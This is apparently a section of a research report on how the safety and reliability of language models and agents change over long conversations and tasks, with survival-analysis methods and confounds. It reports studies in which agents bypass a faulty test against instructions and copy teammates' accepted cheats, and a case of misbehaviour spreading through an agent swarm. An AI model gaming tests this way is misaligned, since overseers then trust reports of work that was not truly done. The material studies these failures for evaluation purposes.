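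*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) supports an S-shaped curve of this kind, but finds that each example adds less evidence than the one before. If safety behaviour follows such a curve in ordinary use, it could stay the same for many turns and then change within a few.

### Harmless and harmful examples together

A typical conversation contains mostly harmless requests and helpful replies. If these taught a model simply to comply with whatever the user asks, then every long conversation would weaken its refusals. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested this by varying the numbers of harmless (*B*) and harmful (*H*) requests that an assistant had already helped with. They then measured how often four models complied with 1,404 new harmful requests and fitted the equation

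log [*P* / (1 − *P*)] = β₀ + β₁ log(*H* + 1) + β₂ log(*B* + 1),

where *P* is the probability of compliance. A positive β₂ means that harmless examples make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request, and a negative one means that they make it less likely. The last column of the table applies the equation to 63 harmless examples, assuming natural logarithms:

| Model | β₂ | Odds of harmful compliance, compared with no harmless examples |
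|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | × 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | × 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | × 1.14 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, before preference training | +0.092 | × 1.47 |

Harmless examples reduced harmful compliance in Gemma and Llama and made little difference in the final version of OLMo. They slightly increased it in GPT-OSS-20B, but this matters little because that model rarely complied even with 128 examples in its context. These results are consistent with Luz de Araujo and colleagues' finding that refusals stayed steady or increased over 100 turns of ordinary dialogue.

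The last row shows an earlier version of OLMo, trained to imitate example replies but not yet trained with DPO. In that version, harmless examples did make harmful compliance more likely. After DPO, the effect was no longer detectable. This comparison between successive versions of one model is good evidence that the training stage matters, though other developers' models may respond differently.

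Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples remind Gemma and Llama of their role as a helpful and harmless assistant. The added examples may instead have reduced compliance just by making the context longer, as padding did for GPT-4.1-nano. Adding the same amount of neutral text in their place would separate the two explanations. The harmless examples came first in these tests, so they didn't move the harmful ones further from the final request. That distance matters because recent exchanges had more influence than earlier ones in every model except GPT-OSS-20B. Reordering the same exchanges changed Gemma's compliance rate by up to 35 percentage points.

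### Self-conditioning

Researchers wrote or selected all the examples in those studies. A model's context also includes its own output, and self-conditioning occurs when errors in that output make later errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that is trivial at each turn. The model receives a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user names a word and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

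The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so each mistake counted only once. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

To find out whether accuracy fell because the context got longer or because it contained errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, any fall in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 had to come from something else, such as context length. Accuracy did fall somewhat in this case, mostly in smaller models, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. As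 the share of errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 dropped steadily, even in the largest models.

Thinking before answering removed the effect of earlier errors on later accuracy. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason first were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that these models didn't refer to their earlier answers. Asking models without this training to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking them to check their previous work gave mixed results. Removing older turns from the context helped, but this works only in tasks where the model doesn't need them.

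The researchers also examined records of failed agent runs from three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, such as when an agent kept rewording a search that had already failed. This is much weaker evidence than the running-sum experiment, because an agent may repeat a failed search when it lacks a better strategy, and nobody reran these cases with the earlier mistakes removed.

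### Errors that persist

An early error can also do lasting damage without making the model more error-prone. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time, with reasoning turned off. The model had to number each record, add two figures and flag any record it had already seen. Serval scored these three tasks separately so that a failure in one couldn't hide or inflate a failure in another.

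In 20 runs of 400 steps, the model never made a numbering mistake, and its error rate in processing the current record changed little. But the hazard of an error in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. In some of these late errors, the model missed a repeat of a record from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and in others it flagged a new record as a duplicate. The hazard still rose when Serval counted only steps that followed an error-free history. Self-conditioning therefore can't be the whole explanation, although this check rests on only five late errors.

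In a further experiment, Serval added 10 to one count in the model's earlier output. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. Its only kind of mistake was relying on its own previous line. Sinha and colleagues' scoring would have counted every later step as correct.

If an agent's history wrongly records that the user has approved a deletion, the agent may delete files for the rest of the run, even if it applies its rules correctly to that record. As with a rule lost in compaction, the failure rate would jump once instead of rising steadily.

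When the correct count was stated before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. A single reminder after the first mistake was less reliable. Serval tested this in a version with irrelevant text inserted before every step, which often caused miscounts. Of the 15 runs with a mistake, eight recovered for at least five steps, but four of those later miscounted again.

### Cheating after a teammate's cheat

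Agents in a team can also learn from each other's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, using programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, so a correct program always fails it. The instructions forbade writing code to get round that test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

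Only 7% of agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Comparing 94% with 7% overstates the effect of the example, because the team instructions also explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. Comparing 94% with 4% is also flawed, because agents in live teams were more likely to see a cheat on problems where cheating was easy, and they were more likely to cheat on those problems anyway. Vaid avoided both difficulties by giving agents prepared records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. With no cheats in the record,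 GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time, gpt-5.6-terra 17% and gpt-5.6-luna 44%. One accepted cheat raised those rates to 86%, 58% and 96%.

An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns how to pass the test and that cheating is tolerated, and both seem to matter. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. Rejection may have only partly prevented cheating because a rejected cheat still contains working code.

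Seeing an accepted cheat on one problem also affected how agents behaved on later problems, but mainly within the same context. Agents that had seen one cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, with no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't. This is consistent with in-context learning, whose effects disappear when the text that caused them is removed.

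Cheating spread in some settings but not others. After seeing an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled "accepted", the share of cheats on one problem grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

### From supplied errors to unprompted failures

The arithmetic experiments show that a model's earlier errors can cause later ones, but they are weak evidence of how strong the effect is for safety behaviour. Each running total depends on the one before, whereas a refusal at turn 30 need not depend on the reply at turn 29. Errors in ordinary summaries hardly depended on each other. Safety training may also help a model resist a bad example in a way that arithmetic skill doesn't. Any such resistance has limits, though, because models often continue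 a harmful answer that somebody else has begun.

It is especially doubtful that thinking protects models outside arithmetic. Vaid's gpt-5.6-luna agents reasoned before acting, and often cited the earlier acceptance as their reason for cheating. A model that can recalculate a sum doesn't need its earlier answers, but the record of what a team has accepted looks relevant, so more careful reasoning may give it more weight. In Menon and colleagues' trading test, reasoning models also struggled to recover after taking over from an agent that had drifted.

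A model may also respond differently to supplied text than to text it wrote itself. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct errors that the researchers had inserted into the models' reasoning. The skill transferred poorly to the models' own errors, and a model that noticed a mistake often repeated it. In one of Vaid's comparisons, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by another agent but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters. Inserted examples could therefore understate the effect of real ones. They could also overstate it, since researchers can insert far more bad behaviour than a model would produce unprompted.

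How much self-conditioning matters in practice depends heavily on how often a first failure occurs. Suppose a model gives an unsafe reply to 0.1% of requests until its first unsafe reply, and to 50% after that. Over 50-turn conversations, its average rate of unsafe replies would be 1.3%, 13 times the rate without self-conditioning, but 95% of the conversations would contain no unsafe replies.

Evidence on unprompted first failures is scarce. The closest comes from Vaid's live teams, where a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case outside a planned experiment, in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it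 may have attracted misbehaving agents more than it caused agents to misbehave.

A more direct test would start from conversations in which a model gave an unsafe reply without being prompted to. Researchers could replace that reply with a safe one, continue both versions with the same user messages and compare the later failure rates. Salmani and Lewis's long conversations would suit this test well, because some of the decline they measured may come from models repeating their own first unsafe answer.

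## How are failure rates calculated at each position?

The share of safe replies falls during Salmani and Lewis's long conversations. Some of the unsafe replies may come from conversations failing for the first time, and others from conversations that failed earlier and never recovered. To separate the two, evaluators have to record when each conversation first fails. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics best known for studying how long patients live, provides methods for this kind of data.

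### Four quantities

Suppose an evaluator scores every reply in a set of conversations as safe or unsafe. At turn *t*, let *m*ₜ be the number of replies and *u*ₜ the number of unsafe ones. Let *n*ₜ be the number of conversations that reach turn *t* without an earlier failure, and *d*ₜ the number of those that fail there. Four quantities follow:

- The rate of unsafe behaviour at turn *t* is *u*ₜ / *m*ₜ.
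- The hazard is *h*(*t*) = *d*ₜ / *n*ₜ.
- The survival curve is *S*(*t*) = [1 − *h*(1)] × [1 − *h*(2)] × … × [1 − *h*(*t*)]. Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier estimate.
- The cumulative chance of failure is *F*(*t*) = 1 − *S*(*t*).

The same formulas work for sentences or agent steps. In this example, 1,000 conversations have a constant hazard of 10%. In the last column, an unsafe reply is followed by another unsafe one 60% of the time, and recovered conversations fail again at the usual 10% rate.

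| Turn | Conversations with no earlier failure | First failures | Hazard | Survival | Cumulative failure | All unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 90% | 10% | 100 (10%) |
| 2 | 900 | 90 | 10% | 81% | 19% | 150 (15%) |
| 3 | 810 | 81 | 10% | 72.9% | 27.1% | 175 (17.5%) |

By turn 3, 27.1% of the conversations have failed, but a conversation that is still safe faces the same risk of failing as it did at turn 1. As in the earlier example of 51 requests, longer conversations can fail more often even if safety doesn't weaken.

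The number of first failures can mislead in the opposite direction. It drops from 100 to 81 only because fewer conversations are left to fail, so charting it by turn would make the model appear to get safer. The rate of unsafe replies rises from 10% to 17.5% only because some conversations keep failing. Of these measures, only the hazard shows that the risk of a first failure hasn't changed. The 54% and 17% that Jamil and Schmitt found at turns 2 and 3 after a safe start were hazards.

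*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the Kaplan–Meier estimate to compare Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, before and after training on multi-turn attacks. A judge model scored each reply from −3 to 3, and the first score below 2 counted as the failure. The retrained model's survival curve was higher on all five benchmarks. The dialogues start harmlessly and become harmful at different turns, so a drop in the curve at turn 6 could just mean that many harmful requests arrive at that turn. Counting turns from the first harmful request would remove this ambiguity.

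### Censored runs

A censored run was safe for as long as it lasted, but the evaluator doesn't know what would have happened next. The Kaplan–Meier estimate counts the run in *n*ₜ only at the turns it reached.

Suppose 450 of the 900 conversations that are still safe after turn 1 end there because the users have what they wanted. At a hazard of 10%, 45 of the other 450 fail at turn 2. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of cumulative failure by turn 2 is still 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Counting the 450 censored conversations as safe through turn 2 gives 145 failures out of 1,000, or 14.5%, which is too low.

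Dropping them gives a failure rate of 145 out of 550, or 26.4%, which is too high because every dropped conversation was safe at turn 1. It also raises the calculated hazard at turn 1 to 100 out of 550, or 18.2%, while the hazard at turn 2 remains 10%. The model then seems to get safer as the conversation goes on, although its actual hazard is constant.

Evaluators can also mistake censored runs for failures. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested an agent based on nemotron-3-ultra 18 times on each of 30 problems. The agent missed 71 of the 540 answers, but in 59 of those cases a limit on steps or tokens had stopped it before it finished. Such runs may fairly count as failures in a measure of task success, but they shouldn't be counted as wrong answers.

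The Kaplan–Meier estimate is accurate only if the censored runs would have failed as often as the runs that continued. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that a step limit is most likely to meet this condition if the evaluator fixes it in advance, as the paper did with limits of 7 to 50 steps on four benchmarks. Runs that end because the agent wrote a command the software couldn't read don't meet the condition, since the agent's own behaviour ended them. Users can cause a similar problem if they tend to leave when a conversation starts to go wrong, because the riskiest conversations then end just before they would have failed, and the measured hazard is too low.

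An agent that finishes its task is a different case, because it can no longer fail at all. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends the Aalen–Johansen estimator for runs that can end in several ways. The cumulative chance of an ending of type *k* is

*F*ₖ(*t*) = Σ *S*(*u* − 1) *h*ₖ(*u*), summed over steps *u* = 1 to *t*,

where *S* is now the share of runs that haven't ended in any way and *h*ₖ is the hazard of that ending. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of leaking a password and an 8% chance of finishing at each step, and that either event ends the run. After 50 steps, about 20% of runs have leaked a password. If the evaluator treats finished runs as censored, the Kaplan–Meier calculation gives 64%, which is the share that would leak a password if no agent ever finished.

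### Independent steps as a baseline

If each step is correct with probability *p*, regardless of earlier steps, a run of *N* steps has a *p*ᴺ chance of containing no errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that is 99% reliable at each step. A run of 69 steps is then slightly more likely than not to contain an error, although the agent is as reliable at step 69 as at step 1. In Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions, the 99th percentile was 1,438 tool calls. An agent would need to be about 99.95% reliable at each call to have an even chance of making no errors over that many.

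An agent with a constant hazard has a half-life, the task length at which its chance of success falls to 50%. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a constant hazard as a simple description of how often agents complete tasks of different lengths. The tasks came from the evaluation organisation METR, which measures a task's length by how long a person would need to complete it.

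Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/λ)ᵏ].

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls over time if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. An agent with a *k* of 0.6 would succeed more often than a constant-hazard agent with the same half-life on tasks twice as long as the half-life (35% against 25%), and less often on tasks a tenth as long as the half-life (84% against 93%). However, these figures compare different tasks, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that tasks with constant but unequal hazards could produce the same pattern.

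### Recovery and dependent errors

The formula *p*ᴺ gives the chance of a run with no errors, but a run with an error can still end well. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is always in one of three states:

- A clean run picks up an error with probability *q* at each step and becomes contaminated.
- A contaminated run recovers with probability *r*, fails irreversibly with probability *b*, or otherwise stays contaminated.
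- A failed run stays failed.

With *q* at 3%, *b* at 5% and no recovery, about 11% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. With a 25% chance of recovery at each step, about 64% have not failed. These values are illustrative, not estimates from real agents. About 95% of runs have at least one error with or without recovery, so a test that stopped at the first error would show no difference between an agent that can recover and one that can't.

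The hazard of irreversible failure also changes with position in this model, even though *q*, *r* and *b* are constant. It is zero at step 1, because an error has to occur before it can do lasting damage. Without recovery, it reaches about 1.1% at step 11 and 2.8% at step 101, as more of the surviving runs carry an uncorrected error. With 25% recovery, it levels off at just under 0.5% within about ten steps. The hazard can therefore rise because uncorrected errors accumulate, even if the agent makes new errors at a constant rate.

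Dependence between errors also makes the baseline inaccurate. If one error makes others more likely, errors concentrate in fewer runs. In the earlier example of self-conditioning, the average rate of unsafe replies was 1.3% over 50 turns, and 95% of conversations contained no unsafe replies. If failures were independent at that rate, only 52% would contain none.

Wang, Wen and colleagues' evidence for such dependence includes results from a coding agent based on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of that gap may exist because failed edits are more common on hard problems.

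They also had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of them, an agent or tool flagged that something had gone wrong, but no response fully removed the error. This doesn't mean that recovery is rare in general, because a run that recovered fully would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Estimating *r* requires successful runs too.

### Hazard regression and the delayed-reward experiment

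Evaluators often want to know how a prompt or setting changes the hazard. A discrete-time hazard regression can estimate this from a table with one row for each run at each step. The outcome is 0 while the run continues without the event and 1 at the step where the event occurs, after which the run has no more rows. A run that fails at step 3 contributes 0, 0, 1, and a censored run contributes only zeros. Ordinary logistic regression then fits

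log [*h*ᵢ(*t*) / (1 − *h*ᵢ(*t*))] = αₜ + **β** · **X**ᵢ,

where *h*ᵢ(*t*) is the hazard for run *i* at step *t* and **X**ᵢ lists the run's settings. Each step has its own αₜ, so the hazard can rise, fall or do both. The coefficients **β** show how much each setting raises or lowers it.

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) applied this method to 84,540 runs of a task based on the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waited or ended the run by eating the marshmallow. The researchers counted agents that waited to the end as censored. They tested one model from each of eight families under 64 combinations of settings, such as whether the agent played a child or an adult and whether it could see what other agents did. Eating early breaks no safety rule, so the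 experiment is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about safety.

Playing a child multiplied the odds of eating at any given step by 8.65, compared with playing an adult. If an adult's hazard at some step were 0.5%, a child's would be about 4.2%. Requiring the agent to question itself before acting raised the odds by 10%, while seeing other agents had no detectable effect.

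The hazard had three main shapes:

- GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low and nearly flat hazard, with occasional late spikes for GPT-4o mini under certain settings.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early peak, with most of the risk in the first two or three steps.
- Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had two peaks, one at the start and a smaller group of failures from about step 14 onwards.

A test of five steps would have missed the later peak in Llama and Devstral. The paper is inconsistent about Qwen3-235B, which it groups with the flat models in one place and the early-peak models in another.

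The paper gives an overall failure rate of 17.6%, but 14,025 early endings out of 84,540 runs is 16.6%. The higher figure is probably an unweighted average of the rates in the 512 combinations of model and settings. The paper also reports that the median failure came at about step 17, which can't be reconciled with its average survival time of 16.5 steps. If more than 80% of runs lasted to the end and half of the others lasted at least 17 steps, the average would be above 17.

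The risk per step was highest at the beginning, although most failures came later. According to the paper's averages, 6.2% of agents ate the marshmallow at the first opportunity, about a third of the 17.6% that had eaten it by the end. The risk over the remaining steps would have to average about 0.7% per step to reach that total.

The regression assumes that a setting has the same effect on the odds at every step. Bogdanov and colleagues' graphs cast doubt on this, because playing a child or an agent that craves marshmallows mainly enlarged the early peak in some models. The odds ratio of 8.65 is therefore an average over steps and models, and could be too low for step 1 and too high for step 15. Letting each setting's effect vary by step would show how much it changes.

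### Time-to-Inconsistency

Cox regression, the best-known method in survival analysis, makes a similar assumption, called proportional hazards. It fits

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) exp(**β** · **X**(*t*)),

where *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline hazard and **X**(*t*) lists factors that may affect the risk, some of which can change during the conversation. If a factor triples the hazard at turn 2, it must also triple it at turn 7.

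*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) tested this assumption with nine models and 700 questions from 39 subjects. The researchers kept only the conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, then followed each for up to eight turns of pushback, with messages such as "Are you sure?" and "That is a stupid response! Think before you answer." They counted the first wrong answer as the event and treated conversations that stayed correct for eight turns as censored.

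The researchers wanted to know whether changes in the user's messages predicted failure. They converted each message into a list of numbers, *e*ₜ, that represents its meaning, and measured the abrupt shift at each turn as

*D*(*t*) = 1 − cos(*e*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ).

The shift between two consecutive messages is zero when they have the same direction in meaning, and it grows as they differ more. The cumulative shift is the sum of the shifts so far.

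Abrupt shifts raised the risk of a wrong answer, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Their effect differed from turn to turn, violating the proportional-hazards assumption (*p* = 0.032). The researchers think continued pressure changes the risk as a conversation progresses. Alternatively, the conversations most sensitive to a sudden shift may fail early, leaving more resistant ones for the later turns. In either case, the hazard ratio is an average effect and shouldn't be used to predict the risk at a particular turn.

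The researchers got better predictions from accelerated failure time models, in which a factor stretches or shrinks the time to failure instead of multiplying the hazard. The average squared error fell from 0.34 to about 0.18. One version had an error of 0.000 at turn 8, which is implausible because 52 of the 140 test conversations never failed. The calculation may have treated these censored conversations as failures at the last turn.

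A larger cumulative shift, by contrast, went with a lower risk. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that models adapt to gradual change, but the evidence for this is weak. The cumulative shift grows only while a conversation survives, so longer conversations tend to have larger totals even if the shifts don't lower the risk. Cox regression largely avoids this problem by comparing conversations at the same turn. The accelerated models used one summary for each whole conversation, so their agreement with the Cox result does little to confirm it. Elsewhere, the paper describes the quarter of conversations with the largest cumulative shift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 turns, which conflicts with the finding of lower risk.

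The messages also came from eight fixed templates. A large abrupt shift may simply mean that the new message is more persuasive, such as one that confidently states a wrong answer. To test the effect of the shift itself, researchers could send the same message after different earlier ones.

A survival curve can also be used to warn of failures in advance. For a conversation that is still safe at turn *t*, the chance of a failure within the next two turns is

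1 − *S*(*t* + 2) / *S*(*t*).

In the example with a constant hazard of 10%, this is always 19%. Li, Krishnan and Padman calculated it from their model's predictions for each test conversation and raised an alert when it passed a threshold. The alerts came before the first wrong answer in 76% of the 88 conversations that failed, and also appeared in 19% of the 52 that didn't. They tested this on recorded conversations, so the results don't show whether acting on an alert would have prevented a failure.

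### When first failure is the wrong measure

The first failure is the right event to measure when it can't be undone, as with a leaked password or a deleted database. It is less suitable when a model can recover or fail repeatedly. If the hazard is a constant 10% per turn, 88% of conversations have failed at least once by turn 20. But if each unsafe reply also has a 40% chance of leading to a safe one, as in the earlier example, only about 20% of the replies at turn 20 are unsafe. The 88% figure matters if one unsafe reply does serious harm, while the 20% figure is more informative about a standing instruction such as "reply in French", where the operator cares how often the model obeys.

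A Markov chain can describe both failure and recovery. If *a* is the chance that a safe reply leads to an unsafe one and *c* the chance that an unsafe reply leads to a safe one, the unsafe rate changes from turn to turn according to

rate(*t* + 1) = rate(*t*) × (1 − *c*) + [1 − rate(*t*)] × *a*,

and settles at *a* / (*a* + *c*). With *a* at 10% and *c* at 40%, that is 20%. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) used a chain of this kind to simulate how models change their answers to maths questions over ten turns. The simulated accuracy at turn 10 was within 0.4% of the true figure for GPT-4.1-nano and within 4% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

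A simple chain assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the latest reply. Self-conditioning would break that assumption if a model that had failed and recovered were still more likely to fail than one that had never failed. Evaluators can check this by comparing two groups of conversations whose latest reply was safe, one with an earlier failure and one without. A higher failure rate in the first group could mean that the earlier failure had a lasting effect, or only that those conversations were harder from the start.

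Evaluators also have to decide which step counts as the failure. In the runs that Claude annotated for Wang, Wen and colleagues, the original error typically came 18% of the way through, and the median gap before its visible result was 67% of the run's length. The hazard in these runs would therefore peak early if evaluators recorded the original error and late if they recorded the result.

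## When is a change with position caused by something else?

An evaluator can calculate a rate or hazard correctly at every position and still draw the wrong conclusion. The responses, tasks and user messages at position 50 often differ from those at position 1, and the judge may be less accurate there. These differences can create a trend even when the model behaves the same throughout, and they can also hide a real change in its behaviour.

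### Short refusals

Refusals are usually short, so most of the text at later positions comes from responses that complied. Suppose a model refuses 600 of 1,000 harmful requests in 20 words each and answers the other 400 in 300 words each. If every word of those answers counts as unsafe, the unsafe share of the text is 40% at the tenth word and 100% at the fiftieth. The share rises only because the refusals end after 20 words; the answers are equally unsafe throughout.

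The size of this effect depends on the style of refusal. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3 8B on different kinds of safe reply. Refusals averaged 17 words in a version trained on fixed phrases and 71 words in a version trained to explain why a request was harmful. On a graph of safety by word position, the second version would look safer for longer only because its refusals took longer to finish.

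One way to avoid this is to keep every request in the denominator and count a finished refusal as safe at all later positions. Zhang and colleagues kept all 520 requests when they measured how often replies contained usable harmful detail. The rate was 20.8% for the version trained to explain and 27.5% for the base model, which had no safety training. If they had divided by only the requests each model engaged with, the rates would have been about 64% and 48%, and the safer model would have looked worse.

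That method measures how much unsafe text users receive at each position. To find out whether answers become less safe as they go on, evaluators can compare early and late passages of each answer.

### Runs that end early

Selection by length also affects agents, but its direction depends on why runs end. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. The runs came from four benchmarks: HotpotQA and GAIA, in which agents look for information, τ²-Bench, in which they serve a simulated customer, and BFCL, in which they call software tools. The published percentages are enough to work out what share of the runs still going at a given step went on to fail the task:

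| Benchmark | All runs | Runs with at least 8 steps | Runs with at least 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36% | 78% | 83% |
| GAIA | 67% | 88% | 100% |
| τ²-Bench | 50% | 49% | 65% |
| BFCL | 59% | 54% | 35% |

The last column is based on only 6 to 54 runs per benchmark, but the difference between GAIA and BFCL is large. Agents that couldn't find an answer in GAIA tended to keep searching, so the late steps came from failing runs. BFCL ends a round as soon as the agent replies without calling a tool, which cut many failing runs short. The error rate by step would therefore tend to rise in GAIA and fall in BFCL, even if the step number had no effect on the agents.

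Early endings can also distort comparisons between models. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five models that produced the runs, but a fairly high share of its steps were correct because it often gave up on difficult tasks before making more mistakes.

An evaluator can detect this kind of selection by comparing the first eight steps of runs that ended soon afterwards with the first eight steps of runs that reached step 16. If the longer runs already had more errors in those early steps, the late error rate partly reflects which runs lasted.

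The labelling rules can create a trend too. Fan and colleagues told their annotators to mark every step that depended on an earlier mistake as incorrect until the agent corrected it. This rule makes sense for training, but it causes incorrect labels to accumulate in later steps. If an agent has a constant 5% chance per step of making a first mistake, never corrects it, and makes all later steps depend on it, the share of steps labelled incorrect is 5% at step 1 and 40% at step 10. The hazard of a first mistake would stay at 5%, because the agent's reliability hasn't changed.

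### Harder tasks and longer outputs

Long outputs often come from harder tasks, so comparing different tasks makes length look more harmful than it is.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to remove this effect by comparing attempts at the same question. They sampled at least 30 attempts per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models. Models were less accurate on science questions where their reasoning was longer on average. But when the attempts at each question were split at the median reasoning length, accuracy was nearly the same in both halves. Most of the fall in accuracy therefore seems to come from differences between questions, although the halves may also be similar because length varies less within a question than between questions. The result was similar for coding tasks, which they split by the number of actions.

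What did differ between the halves was a measure the researchers call error-incoherence:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Bias is the part of the error that recurs in every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Incoherence was considerably higher in the longer attempts.

This doesn't mean that the longer attempts were less safe. In the coding tasks, an attempt passes or fails each test. If a test has a pass rate of *q*, its total error is 1 − *q* and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so its incoherence, which is variance divided by total error, is *q*. Applied to a single safety question, the same formula would give an incoherence of 0.99 for a model that gave an unsafe reply once in 100 attempts, and zero for a model that gave one every time.

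Over many tests, incoherence depends on how the failures are distributed. It is 0.5 if every test passes half the time, but zero if half the tests always pass and the rest always fail, although the error rate is 50% in both cases. The longer attempts therefore failed about as often as the shorter ones, but less predictably. In a reply to *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, one of the researchers suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one transcript are correlated. Both of those matter more for measuring safety by position.

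Hägele and colleagues also asked models about their attitudes, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. When models answered in their own words, their answers generally varied more on questions that led to longer reasoning. But this result comes from comparing different questions, so it lacks the control used for science and coding. Answers can also vary and all be safe, and a model's statements about itself may not match its actions.

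Even comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question can mislead. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one can. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. A model may also be undecided from the start and reason for longer as a result.

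Assigning the length avoids some of these problems. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. But attempts that happened to be long were more incoherent. A study that only observed natural lengths could therefore have led a developer to shorten the reasoning, even though a larger budget was better.

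Difficulty also complicates the evidence that an agent's hazard falls during a task. Hamilton (2026), whose analysis persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard, concedes that task length and difficulty are "basically the same thing" in METR's data. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation that doesn't involve a hazard. In the Bradley–Terry model, a contestant with score *s* beats one with score *d* with probability *s* / (*s* + *d*). If *d* is a task's duration, a model that completes half the tasks of a given length will complete a third of those twice as long. The falling-hazard curve predicts 35%, so success rates alone can hardly show whether agents become more reliable during a task or longer tasks are just harder.

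### Requests with different risks

The hazard can fall even if every request keeps exactly the same risk. Suppose that 500 requests have a 1% chance of a first unsafe reply at each turn and another 500 have a 30% chance. The last column of the table shows the same requests with a safeguard that halves both risks:

| Turn | Low-risk requests still safe before the turn | High-risk requests still safe before the turn | Pooled hazard | Pooled hazard with the safeguard |
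|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 15.5% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 495 | 350 | 13.0% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 490 | 245 | 10.7% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 457 | 20 | 2.2% | 3.3% |

The pooled hazard falls because the high-risk requests fail early and drop out of the calculation. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's ruses*, described the same effect in populations of people, animals and machines, and warned that a policy based on the population's pattern could be wrong for the individuals in it. An operator who saw the hazard fall from 15.5% to 2.2% might relax monitoring after turn 10, even though a high-risk request that had survived that long would still have a 30% chance of failing at the next turn.

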